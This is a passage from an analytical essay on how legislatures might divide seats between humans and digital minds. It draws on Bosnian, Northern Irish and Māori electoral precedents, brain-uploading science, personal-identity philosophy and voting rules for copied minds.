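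The Grand Chamber also held that Kovačević was not a victim of discrimination. The earlier applicants had wanted to stand for office, but he was challenging the electoral system in general and had not shown a direct enough harm to himself as a voter. Vanspauwen points out that the judges did not need to decide this, since they had already rejected the case, and thinks they wanted to avoid a clash with a national constitution. Judge Vehabović, who dissented, called the decision a "strategic retreat" that closed the Court to voters with similar complaints. Joseph Marko, who had acted for Kovačević, also warned of wide consequences. Verfassungsblog's *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025) replied that Marko had left out much of what made the application inadmissible.

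European human rights law protects people whom ethnic seats shut out, but the European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether a Croat may have three times the political weight of a Bosniak. Equal seats for humans and digital minds would avoid the defect found in *Sejdić and Finci* if every citizen belonged to one group or the other. The person most likely to bring such a case would be someone who fitted neither group, such as a human with hardware in place of much of her brain. A government could argue that equal seats were necessary to keep the peace, but by the Court's reasoning that argument would weaken as the two groups learned to live together.

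A chamber's purpose may also matter. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutions, considered a 2006 proposal to limit the House of Peoples mainly to exercising the veto. It thought that excluding the Others from such a chamber might have a legitimate aim, because the constitution gave the veto only to the three peoples. It had objected to excluding them from a full legislative chamber.

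American law is stricter about elections restricted by ancestry. Hawaii once let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for the trustees of an agency that managed funds for Native Hawaiians. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this down in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) because it found that the state was using ancestry as a proxy for race. The Court distinguished elections within Native American tribes, which it regards as partly sovereign communities choosing their own leaders. A human-only election could resemble Hawaii's if humans shared a legislature with digital minds, or a tribe's if humans governed themselves within a larger polity.

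### Choosing a side in Northern Ireland

Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, every member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, but no voter, designates as a unionist, a nationalist or "other". No group has reserved seats, so each side's numbers follow the votes it wins. The two sides are equal in the rules for important decisions, which need either a majority that includes majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or support from 60 percent of the members voting, including at least 40 percent of each side. McGarry and O'Leary regard the agreement's power-sharing as mostly liberal, with designation as its corporate element.

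David Trimble, the Ulster Unionist leader, resigned as First Minister in July 2001 because the IRA had not begun to disarm. He stood again in November, after it had begun. He and Mark Durkan, the nationalist candidate for deputy First Minister, needed majorities among both unionist and nationalist members. On November 2 about 70 percent of the members who voted supported them, but unionists rejected them by 30 votes to 29. Four days later three members of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, redesignated as unionists, and the pair won the unionist vote by 31 to 29.

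Three people who had never claimed to be unionists supplied the unionist majority by changing their designation. No voter had changed sides, and no unionist who opposed Trimble had changed his mind. The switch gave Northern Ireland a government that lasted less than a year. It also showed how easily people outside a side could supply its consent. Since 2006 the law has allowed members to change designation between elections only if they change party.

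Parliament in London also changed how the Assembly fills the top posts, so that the two largest parties on opposite sides usually nominate the First Minister and deputy without a vote. This removed the need for redesignation but made it easier for one party to block a government. After the May 2022 election, the Democratic Unionist Party refused to nominate anyone until February 2024. For most of that time the Assembly couldn't elect a speaker.

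The rules also put politicians who reject both labels at a disadvantage. The number of members designated as other rose from 8 of 108 in 1998 to 18 of 90 in 2022. They can stand for any seat and their votes count towards the overall total, so they are better off than Sejdić and Finci were. But their votes can't count towards either side's majority, and as more voters choose them, fewer people have a representative whose vote counts in every test.

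### Choosing a roll in New Zealand

In 1867, New Zealand's parliament created four seats for Māori, the country's indigenous people. In proportion to their population, Māori would have had about 15. The number stayed at four until the 1990s regardless of how many Māori there were, which kept them underrepresented.

People of Māori descent have been able to choose between the Māori roll and the general roll since 1975. Nobody else can join the Māori roll. Since 2023, voters of Māori descent have been able to switch rolls at any time except in the months just before an election. Those on the Māori roll vote in one of the Māori electorates, which together cover the whole country. Those on the general roll vote in the ordinary electorate where they live. Anyone may stand in a Māori electorate, whatever their ancestry.

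Under a 1993 law, the number of Māori seats depends on the share of Māori voters who choose the Māori roll. For example, if there are 900,000 people of Māori descent and half of Māori voters choose the Māori roll, officials count 450,000 people, including children, as the Māori electoral population. If an average electorate has 65,000 people, Māori get seven seats. If only a third of Māori voters chose the roll, they would get five. The number of seats reached seven in 2002 and has not changed since.

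A voter on either roll therefore has about the average weight. The seats guarantee Māori voters representatives who answer to them, but don't give those voters extra power to win votes in parliament. Under this rule, humans who were 1 percent of a population would get 1 percent of the seats, enough to be heard but not to block anything.

Most Māori members of parliament don't hold Māori seats. In *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament*, Rātana (2026) counts 36 members of Māori ancestry, about 27 percent of the 131 in the new parliament, based on preliminary results of the November 2026 election. At most seven of them can represent Māori electorates. David Seymour, who leads the Act party, argues that Māori get elected anyway and that a separate roll creates division. In *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum*, Oliver (2026) reports that Seymour may ask for a binding referendum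 on abolishing the seats, perhaps in November 2027. Te Pāti Māori, the Māori party, says the Crown needs the seats to honour its treaty with Māori.

The quarrel is partly about strategic voting. New Zealanders cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and the party votes decide how many seats each party deserves. A party that wins more electorates than that keeps the extra seats, and parliament grows beyond its usual 120 members. Rātana (2026), in *Te Pāti Māori holds five seats despite turmoil, as Greens surge*, reports that Te Pāti Māori was leading in five of the seven Māori electorates, while Labour dominated the party vote there. Supporters who split their votes this way can win more seats for the two parties combined. Act blames the Māori seats for this, but Chris Bishop of the National Party, which also gained extra seats, warned his own party against what he called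 "gaming the system". The incentive comes from having two votes, so it would exist without a Māori roll.

The choice of roll also affects everyone else. Farrar (2026), in *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang*, estimates from the provisional results that National would probably lose nine general electorates if everyone on the Māori roll switched to the general roll. In Northland, its 21-point lead would become a 5-point deficit. The estimate assumes that people would vote the same way on either roll, but it suggests that a few thousand people in the right electorate could decide a close race by filling in a form to change rolls, without moving house.

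The seats remain controversial even though Māori voters can choose between rolls. In *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders*, written after the final count, Tahana (2026) describes the relationship between the Crown and Māori as the worst in generations.

### What switching can and can't do

Switching helped to break deadlocks in France and Northern Ireland, where representatives changed groups while the people they represented stayed in theirs. Representatives of humans and digital minds could also switch groups, even if nobody could change which kind of mind they were. A chamber could ask its members to designate themselves as defenders of human interests or of digital interests, and a digital mind could honestly choose to defend humans.

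Letting digital minds register with the human side would be easy to abuse. With 99 digital minds to each human, if slightly more than one digital mind in 99 did so, they would outnumber the humans. Croats complained about Komšić when the other group was only three times their size. The obvious defense is to make changing sides harder, as Northern Ireland did, or to let only humans choose the human members, as some Lebanese Christians wanted for their own seats. Either would protect the group's control over its seats but give up the openness that made unequal shares easier to accept.

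For people whom the groups exclude, being able to switch groups matters less than having seats that aren't reserved for any group. A Māori voter who leaves the Māori roll still has a full vote, because New Zealand also has a general roll with most of the seats. A Lebanese citizen who gives up a sect, or a Bosnian who won't identify as Bosniak, Croat or Serb, can't hold a reserved seat. If humans and digital minds each held half the seats, none would be left for anyone who belonged to neither group.

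## Uploading as a way from one kind to the other

Uploading might let people, not just their representatives, cross from one kind of mind to the other. If a human could become a digital mind and still be the same person, the two kinds would not be completely closed, and some of what is true of Californians and Wyoming might also be true of humans and digital minds.

### How to upload a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. Researchers first record a living brain's activity to learn how its neurons behave. They then map its structure, down to the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. Finally, they build a computer model from both sets of data, test it against recordings they held back, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

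Current methods of mapping a brain destroy it. After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Destructive uploading would do this to a whole human brain and run the resulting model. Non-destructive uploading would collect the same detail from a living brain without damaging it. Gradual uploading would replace a person's neurons a few at a time with devices that do the same job, until no biological neurons were left. Nobody can yet do any of these to a human.

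The largest brain mapped completely so far is a fruit fly's. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a wiring diagram of 166,700 neurons, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor even with help from AI. Mapping a mouse brain is much harder. One American project aims to image up to ten cubic millimeters of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam electron microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in that time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. By 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons in it, out of about 16,000 cells.

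The fly map became a craze online in September 2026, when people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains why nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how the neurons respond. One well-known model fills the gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and scaling all the connections by a single number, found by trial and error. This is enough to reproduce some simple behavior, but most of the online demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly in the Beat Saber video had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

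Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the lack of data. Researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons, and memory now limits these simulations more than processing speed does. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs.

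Scanners that leave the brain intact record far less detail. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The project will use magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Neither method can track individual neurons. The model may predict brain activity well, but it would be a composite of roughly 100 people and not an upload of any of them.

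Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Only an emulation would be an upload. If uploads had political rights that other software lacked, election officials would need to tell the two apart, but the field has no standard test for this.

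### Uploading compared with moving house

| | Moving from California to Wyoming | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | About $10,000 a person, on Glassman's assumption | Trillions of dollars for the mapping alone, at recent prices |
| **Choice** | Free in law, limited by jobs, family and money | Depends on how well people can live without uploading |
| **Reversibility** | She can move back | No known way back into a biological brain |
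| **Does the same person arrive?** | Yes | Philosophers disagree |
| **Does the original stay behind?** | No | Yes, if the scan leaves the brain intact |
| **Who can make the journey?** | Any American who can afford it | Humans, but not digital-born minds |

In recent work on zebrafish larvae, Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $100, down from $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a roundworm. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are also larger and harder to trace. The price per neuron would have to fall by a factor of 860 million for mapping a brain to cost no more than moving to Wyoming. AI could lower the price quickly, since much of the expense has been human proofreading. But each person would need a separate scan, whereas copying an upload afterwards could be very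 cheap.

Even if uploading were free, a human who uploaded would exchange a heavier vote for a lighter one, whereas a Californian can move to a state where votes carry more weight. With 99 digital minds to each human, the person's voting weight would fall from 50 to just over 0.5. Digital-born minds would start with the lighter vote, and uploading would give them no way to get a heavier one. The option to switch would therefore belong only to humans, who have the least reason to complain about their votes.

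Uploading would also help humans by giving them a way out of a permanent minority. A human who kept losing votes about farmland could become a digital mind and stop needing food. This would weaken humans' case for extra seats without making those seats more acceptable to digital minds.

The averaging that softens unequal votes over a lifetime also works only if people move both ways. A digital-born mind could expect to spend no time in the human unit, so its lifetime weight would stay just over 0.5. Suppose a human uploads at 40 and the upload runs for another 960 years. If the two are one person and the populations stay the same, the average weight over the thousand years is about 2.5, nearly five times the digital-born mind's.

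A way back, perhaps running a digital mind in a lab-grown brain, could change this. The closest existing work is very far from that. *Hybrid human-mouse brain created in landmark lab experiment* (McRae, 2026) reports that a team led by Stanford researchers integrated brain tissue grown from human stem cells into mice. *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue* (EconoTimes, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, in which researchers transplanted four small pieces of tissue into each mouse. After three months, human-derived tissue made up 91.9 percent of the combined cortical volume of seven mice. The tissue showed organized electrical activity, but maze tests did not establish what the human-derived neurons contributed.

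Once brain tissue has been grown, putting a particular mind into it would still require setting the strengths of trillions of synapses in living cells. A digital-born mind might also work in a way that no human brain could reproduce, and altering it to fit could turn it into a different mind.

If scientists solved all this, the effect would depend on how many minds could return. Suppose 2 percent of humans upload each year and an equal number of digital minds, chosen by lot, take their places in biological brains. Leaving births and deaths aside, a mind that starts out digital could expect to spend about three months of the next sixty years in the human unit. Its average weight would rise from 0.51 to 0.71. A person who starts out human would still average about 29, or 41 times as much. An unrestricted return route would even out the weights more, but it would do so by filling the human unit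 with former digital minds, who could then outvote the people the unit was meant to protect.

### Does the same person arrive?

A woman who moves from Los Angeles to Cheyenne is clearly the same person when she arrives. It isn't obvious that an upload of Ana would still be Ana. Asking the upload wouldn't help, because it would remember Ana's childhood and say it was Ana whether or not she had survived.

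Bostrom and Shulman hold that emulating a human brain can be a form of survival, much like regaining consciousness after a coma, and that a digital mind can survive a move from one computer to another. If they are right, uploading is a kind of migration, and the upload could reasonably claim to keep whatever migrants keep, such as their debts, marriages and right to vote somewhere. But Bostrom and Shulman put their propositions forward tentatively and don't argue for this one at length. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed offer a little support, since they judged brain simulations the type of computer system most likely to be capable of subjective experience in principle, though an upload could have experiences without being the same person as the original.

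David Chalmers argues in his 2010 article *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that a person could survive the gradual replacement of their brain. He imagines replacing 1 percent of the brain each month with circuits that do the same work. No single month's replacement seems to end the person's life, so the person after a hundred months seems to be the one who began. Chalmers is less certain about other methods. If a scan left the original alive, most people would say that the original was still the person and the upload was somebody else. It is unclear why destroying the original should change who the upload is.

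The argument from small steps isn't conclusive. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, but eventually the heap is gone. Still, if Chalmers is right, a person can migrate between kinds without crossing a border at any particular moment, so lawmakers would have to choose where to put the border. If people became digital when more than half their brain was hardware, the operation in the fifty-first month would cut a voter's weight from 50 to about 0.5, and some people would presumably stop after the fiftieth month to avoid this.

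Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider challenge Chalmers's optimism in *The Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012). Ordinary objects, including people, seem to follow continuous paths through space. Destructive uploading turns a brain into data and builds something from the data elsewhere, possibly in several places at once. One person can't be identical to two separate uploads, and it would be odd if her survival depended on how many computers received the file. They also doubt that a person would survive gradual replacement.

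On their view, uploading isn't migration. Destructive uploading kills a human and creates a digital mind with that human's memories, which is closer to an heir than to a migrant. Telling people who keep losing votes that they could upload would be telling them to die. Humans would have no way to leave their unit, so they would need as much protection as if uploading didn't exist.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit doubts that identity is what people should care about. He imagines a machine that scans a traveler on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In one version, the traveler stays alive on Earth but will soon die of heart failure. Parfit thinks having the replica live on is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica continues the traveler's memories, intentions and character. Several later people can continue one person's memories, intentions and character, even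 though she can't be identical to all of them.

So for Parfit, Ana could have what matters in survival even if the upload isn't Ana. Migration then keeps much of its appeal despite Corabi and Schneider's objection, but election officials still wouldn't know how many votes to issue, because every copy continues Ana's life equally well. Parfit's view also weakens the appeal to a lifetime average. His relation comes in degrees, and an upload that had run for a thousand years might have very little in common with the human it came from. Ana's heavy vote at 30 would then do about as little to make up for the upload's light one as a grandmother's heavy vote does to make up for her grandchild's light one.

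### Ana's twelve minds

Suppose Ana uploads without destroying her brain, and the upload makes ten copies of itself. There are now twelve minds, one biological and eleven digital. A polity that gives each kind equal seats has to decide where these minds vote and how many votes they have. None of the four rules below comes from existing electoral law, although Shulman and Bostrom raised the idea of copies sharing votes.

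| Membership rule | Minds in the human unit | Minds in the digital unit | Votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substrate** | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| **Human origin** | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| **Declaration** | Those who choose it | The rest | 12 |
| **Shared vote** | Needs a further rule | Needs a further rule | 1 |

A substrate rule is the easiest to apply and keeps copies out of the human unit. But a minute after the scan, Ana and the first upload could have the same memories and opinions, while her vote would weigh 99 times as much. Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which hardware alone makes no difference to moral status, would give the two the same status. They still allow different treatment for beings with different interests, and they note that the ease of copying digital minds may call for different rules about reproduction. Ana needs food and the upload doesn't,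 so she could have a claim to more say about farmland, but it is harder to see why her opinion about prison sentences should count for more.

An origin rule seems better for Ana's upload, which keeps its place among humans when its hardware changes. However, the rule also lets anyone with a scan and enough computers add members to the human unit. In a polity with 1,000 biological humans, 91 people doing what Ana did would add 1,001 uploads to the human roll, a majority. A single upload could do the same by making 1,000 copies. The human half of the chamber would then represent a majority that doesn't need food or air, and biological humans could lose every vote within their own unit.

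The origin rule also conflicts more sharply with the other principle, ontogeny non-discrimination. Suppose a company builds a digital-born mind with the same functionality and experience as Ana's upload. The two need the same amount of electricity and have the same hopes, but the upload votes with the humans and the digital-born mind doesn't, only because of their origins. Different interests might justify treating Ana and her upload differently, but these two minds have the same interests. Bostrom and Shulman mention theories on which relationships can raise a being's moral status, and Ana's upload may have a human mother who loves it. But a digital-born mind could also have a human family.

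Lawyers have begun to consider similar problems with modified humans. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, expects people with moderate enhancements to count as human, but suggests that extreme enhancements, such as a consciousness spread across biological and artificial parts, could put a person's right to vote in doubt. Blodgett-Ford also suggests that if technology can change a person's ancestry, ancestry may be too artificial a basis for denying anyone the vote, though it might still matter to a group that governs itself, such as an indigenous tribe. By that reasoning, human origin would make more sense as a test for membership in a self-governing human community than for representation in half of a shared legislature.

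Declaration avoids classifying minds by substrate or origin, so it is the easiest to reconcile with both principles. All twelve could choose the human unit, and the heavier vote would give them a reason to. As Northern Ireland's Assembly showed, a few people can decide a group's consent by changing their designation. Sejdić, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, would not claim an identity he didn't have, but Ana's uploads could sincerely call themselves human because they remember being human. A digital-born mind has no such memories, so if everyone declared honestly, the rule could produce much the same roll as a test of human origin, with the same opening for copies.

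Sharing a vote removes the reward for copying, but it can be hard on Ana. If the twelve decide by majority how to cast their vote, she loses whenever the uploads agree on a different choice. If each holds a twelfth of a vote, she has lost eleven-twelfths of hers, even though she may not have wanted the ten extra copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could copy digital minds without their consent. Under the equal split, a thief who ran a thousand more copies of Ana's upload would reduce her vote to 1/1,012.

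A combined rule would be fairer to Ana. She could keep a full vote in the human unit, while her upload and its copies shared one vote in the digital unit. The eleven would then have no more power than a single upload, so nobody could dilute Ana's vote by making more copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related minds might share some rights and responsibilities, such as a common reputation, which supports a shared vote while the copies are still alike. After fifty years of separate lives, however, they could be eleven people with different jobs and politics who shared one vote only because of their common origin. Digital-born minds would need a similar rule, or their makers could multiply votes by copying them, which Ana's upload couldn't do.

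Humans would probably write the first membership rule before there were any uploads to consult. Blodgett-Ford argues that a voting system isn't legitimate if its authors hand it to beings who had no part in designing or ratifying it. If the rule favored humans, equal seats would make it hard to correct, because the human half of the chamber could block any change.

### When the human unit shrinks

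Under a substrate rule, everyone who uploads destructively leaves the human unit. The unit keeps its half of the seats, so each remaining member's vote counts for more. Suppose a polity starts with 1,000 humans and 99,000 digital minds, and only uploading changes the numbers.

| Humans who have uploaded | Humans left | Weight of a human vote | Weight of a digital vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.505 |
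| 500 | 500 | 100 | 0.503 |
| 900 | 100 | 500 | 0.501 |
| 999 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.500 |

Votes in rural Alabama gained weight in the same way as people moved out. Each existing digital mind loses very little weight, since nearly all the extra weight comes from the people who upload. The bigger change for the existing digital minds is that it takes far fewer people to stop a law. In a single human constituency, the number of voters needed for a majority falls from 501 to 51 once 900 people have left.

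Those who stayed might also differ in their beliefs from those who left, since people who agreed with Chalmers would have less reason to avoid uploading than people who agreed with Corabi and Schneider. The human half of the chamber could therefore come to represent mostly people who think uploading is death, and they would have a veto over laws governing uploads.

One response would be to reduce the human share of the seats as humans uploaded, as New Zealand's formula would reduce the number of Māori seats if voters left the Māori roll. This would keep human and digital votes closer to equal weight, but the digital majority would gain from every human who uploaded. If humans keep a fixed half of the seats, pressing them to upload gains the majority no seats until the last human has uploaded.

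People might still be pressured to upload. Bostrom and Shulman expect that once people can modify minds easily, employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family may press them to do so. They also expect that uploading could make a person think orders of magnitude faster. An employer who can choose between a fast upload and a slow human might not need to threaten anyone. Chalmers writes that he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were staying in an increasingly slow biological body, and many people might make the same choice for the same reason.

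Economic pressure alone doesn't make a move unfree in the ordinary sense. People who leave a town after its factory closes are still exercising a right to travel. But a worker who moves to Denver can go back if the job disappears, while a person who uploads may be unable to return and may not even survive the process. The digital majority could also control the pressure. If it let data centers take over farmland until few people could afford to eat, humans could choose to upload much as tenants choose to leave a house after the landlord cuts off the heat. The choice would be much freer if humans could live well without uploading. Bostrom and Shulman think a case can be made for guaranteeing everyone at least a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming something other than human.

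Blodgett-Ford describes another danger for people who decline. If enhancements became common, everyone else might see unenhanced humans as disabled and take away their vote. Equal seats would guard against this in law, but they would also give each unenhanced person more power as the group shrank, which could make the rest of society more eager to abolish the group's privileges.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest stronger standards of informed consent for changes to a mind, and a procedure in which earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. The second safeguard is useful because a change can alter what a person wants, so being content afterwards doesn't prove that the change was a good idea. It would work well for an upload considering further changes, but not for destructive uploading itself, because any saved state would already be digital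 and the biological person would be gone. A non-destructive scan would let Ana watch her upload for a year and then say whether she approved. By then, though, the upload would be living its own life, and a veto could mean ending that life.

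## Copying, population growth and a share that stays fixed

Destructive uploading moves minds from the human unit to the digital one, so with 8 billion humans it could add at most 8 billion digital minds. Copying has no such limit, because the makers of digital minds can add as many as their hardware will run.

### From one digital mind per human to a thousand

The table assumes 8 billion humans and an equal split of the seats. For comparison, the last column gives the human share if seats were allocated in proportion to population.

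| Digital minds | Digital minds per human | Weight of a human vote | Weight of a digital vote | Human share if seats followed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 80 billion | 10 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 9% |
| 560 billion | 70 | 35.5 | 0.507 | 1.4% |
| 8 trillion | 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |

If humans and digital minds have equal representation as groups, a human vote outweighs a digital one by the number of digital minds per human. At 70 to 1, the difference in voting weight is about as large as the largest between states in the U.S. Senate. A digital population that starts equal to the human population reaches that ratio after just over six doublings, and 1,000 to 1 after ten. The population ratio between the most and least populous states has doubled only two or three times since 1790.

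The best available forecasts of how fast this could happen come from Caviola and Saad's survey. The median estimated chance that someone creates a digital mind was 40 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050, but the 67 respondents disagreed widely. For 2040, the median was about 50 percent among the digital-minds researchers and among the AI researchers and policy experts, 35 percent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among the professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

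Assuming the first digital mind appeared by 2040, respondents' median estimate was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a thousand humans in 1 year, a million in 2 years, a billion in 5 and a trillion in 10. The average estimates were about 13, 33, 89 and 498 years, even excluding answers of "never", because a few respondents expected much slower growth. One respondent pointed out that the assumption itself favors fast growth, because if someone can make a digital mind by 2040, making more is presumably easy.

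Respondents who expected fast growth argued that the hardware used to train the first digital mind could run many copies of it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, add a commercial motive. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its makers can profit by selling its services on a large scale. Energy, capital, regulation and public opposition could slow this growth.

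These forecasts are of welfare capacity and convert only roughly into numbers of voters. The survey counted only minds with at least about as much capacity for welfare as a typical human, so a billion humans' worth of welfare capacity would mean at most about a billion minds, and possibly far fewer. Caviola and Saad looked for a rule for where one digital mind ends and another begins, but they found no suitable one and left the question open.

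Even so, under the median forecasts there would be at most one digital mind for every eight humans five years after the first digital mind, so with equal seats digital minds would be the smaller group and have the heavier votes. If the constitution gave them half the seats when there were a thousand of them, each would have 4 million times the average weight. Ten years after the first, there could be as many as 125 for every human. A society that wanted to protect humans could avoid the early imbalance by giving digital minds seats in proportion to their numbers, up to a limit of half. This would guarantee humans at least half the seats, but representation would be equal only once digital minds had caught up in number.

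A population that grows from one billion minds to a trillion in five years doubles about every six months. At that pace, the two populations would go from equal size to a ratio of 70 to 1 in about three years, half a senator's term. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that very fast technological change wouldn't speed up everything equally, because people would still think at the same pace and many institutions would keep their rigid schedules. The United States reapportions the House of Representatives after a census every ten years. Doubling every six months for ten years is a millionfold increase, so seats assigned by such a census would be out of date almost at once. A share fixed at half wouldn't need updating as the populations changed, although the reasons for choosing half might no longer hold.

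The digital electorate could also change completely without growing. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor frequently erasing obsolete minds and replacing each with a copy of the newest edition, which could start work immediately. After six years, a digital unit might have none of the voters who elected its senators left to judge them, whereas Wyoming would still have at least some.

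### Copies win no seats

Equal seats for kinds of mind have one advantage that equal seats for places lack. The digital unit gets no more seats when more digital minds are made, so nobody can use copying to shift power from humans to digital minds.

Most other ways of allocating seats would reward copying. If seats were allocated by population, an increase from 10 digital minds per human to 1,000 would cut the human share of seats from 9 percent to 0.1 percent. Under Penrose's square-root rule, the human share would fall more slowly, from 24 percent to 3 percent.

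California can't gain senators by growing either, but hardly anyone has children or moves to California to gain power in Washington, so equal seats protect small states from a minor threat. A more realistic threat is that newcomers take over a small state, and equal seats don't prevent that. A few hundred thousand Californians could capture Wyoming's two Senate seats by settling there. Digital minds couldn't capture a human seat this way, even if there were a trillion of them, because they couldn't join the human unit. Barring them from joining makes unequal votes harder to accept, but it also protects the human seats from capture. This works only if the membership rule keeps copies out, which a test of human origin would fail to do in a case like Ana's.

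Copying would still affect who controls the digital unit's own seats. Suppose the unit has 80 billion voters, split evenly between two parties, and a company makes 8 billion copies of a mind that always votes for the first party. That party would then have 48 billion of 88 billion votes, or 54.5 percent. If a simple majority of the whole unit chose all fifty of its members, the copies would give the party half the legislature. Under proportional representation, they would give it about two more seats. Equal seats would limit the effect to the digital half of the legislature, but wouldn't prevent the mass production of loyal voters that worries Bostrom and Shulman.

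Other digital minds would be harmed first, because they would lose control of their own representation. Humans would keep their veto but could lose allies. If the digital members were divided, some of them might support a law that most humans wanted, but if a single faction held all the digital seats, humans could pass no law without its consent.

Humans could also make the copies, and equal seats give the two kinds equal power only if neither can create the other's voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to protect humans indefinitely might be to create a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the protections. If those minds elected the digital members, humans would effectively control both halves of the chamber, and the digital unit's veto would protect only the digital minds who agreed with humans.

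### How many votes for a copy?

A system of equal seats would therefore still need voting rules for copies. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks what would happen to the principle of one person, one vote if people could be copied repeatedly. It calls uploads "ems", a term from the economist Robin Hanson.

Under vote-sharing, Ana and her copies would have one vote between them. Shulman and Bostrom defend this rule by asking what humans would accept for themselves. If people could make any number of exact copies of themselves, few would want elections to depend on who could afford the most copies.

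But the rule fits uploads better than digital-born minds, because a human who uploads has a vote to share and a company that builds a digital mind does not. If the first mind of each design gets one vote and its copies share it, a trillion minds of the same design have a trillionth of a vote each, however different their lives have been. A company could also get around the rule by building slightly different minds and calling each an original. Officials would have to decide how different a design must be to count as new, and each one they accepted would get a whole vote.

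Another option is to make copies wait before they can vote. Human children wait 18 years, and by then they have usually developed opinions of their own. A waiting period would give copies time to diverge too, but it is hard to say how long it should be. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, so a mind might experience a thousand years during a one-year wait. A mind that its owners erased after a month would never vote. A company could also still swing an election by making its copies far enough in advance.

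Officials could instead test for divergence and give a copy a vote once it differed enough from the original. But makers could add trivial differences to help their copies pass. If officials tested political opinions, a copy's right to vote could depend on whether it disagreed with the original. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Tennessee could not use the way newcomers might vote as a reason to keep them from voting. Officials who tested copies' opinions would be making the same mistake as Tennessee.

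A third approach is to regulate the making of minds and give each one a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas of reproductive permits, or a bond large enough to cover the new mind's needs. A bond would keep people from creating minds they couldn't support, but it wouldn't stop a rich company from buying an election. Quotas could prevent that, but whoever issued the permits would be choosing the future electorate. Enforcement would also be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman say society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, and to monitor privately owned computers. Some minds would still be created illegally. Giving them full votes would reward the people who made them, but denying them votes would punish minds who had done nothing wrong.

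The rules have very different effects on the balance between humans and digital minds. Suppose there are no reserved seats, every human votes, and 8 trillion digital minds descend from 1,000 originals. Their number has doubled every year, and nobody has deleted any.

| Rule | Digital votes | Human share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Every mind votes** | 8 trillion | 0.1% |
| **Copies vote after one year** | 4 trillion | 0.2% |
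| **Copies vote after 18 years** | 30.5 million | 99.6% |
| **Copies share the original's vote** | 1,000 | More than 99.99% |
| **Permits allow one digital mind per human** | 8 billion | 50% |

Sharing votes would make a fixed human share unnecessary, but only by taking nearly all political power from the digital minds. An 18-year wait to vote would have much the same effect while the population was growing fast. If the growth then stopped, the waiting minds would reach voting age over the next 18 years and the human share would fall to 0.1 percent. With a one-year wait, humans would need protection almost immediately.

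Permits look better, because if the law never allowed more digital minds than humans, humans would keep at least half the votes and everyone's vote would weigh the same. But trillions of minds would never exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain that whether this is a loss depends on population ethics. On many views that value creating good new lives, the loss would be enormous. On a strict person-affecting view, we have duties only to people who already exist or will exist anyway, so preventing these minds from existing would wrong nobody. Someone who holds that view has a strong reason to prefer capping the number of digital minds to capping their share of seats, because minds who already exist can object that their votes count for less. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to reduce the harm climate change does to future generations,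 which most people would reject.

These rules respond to people making minds to win votes. Humans could also become a tiny minority without any such plan, if trillions of digital minds with separate lives and opinions were created for ordinary economic reasons. A fair voting rule for copies would have to give those minds votes, and humans would still be outnumbered. Such a rule could replace a fixed human share only if copying were the main cause of the imbalance.

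### What the votes are for

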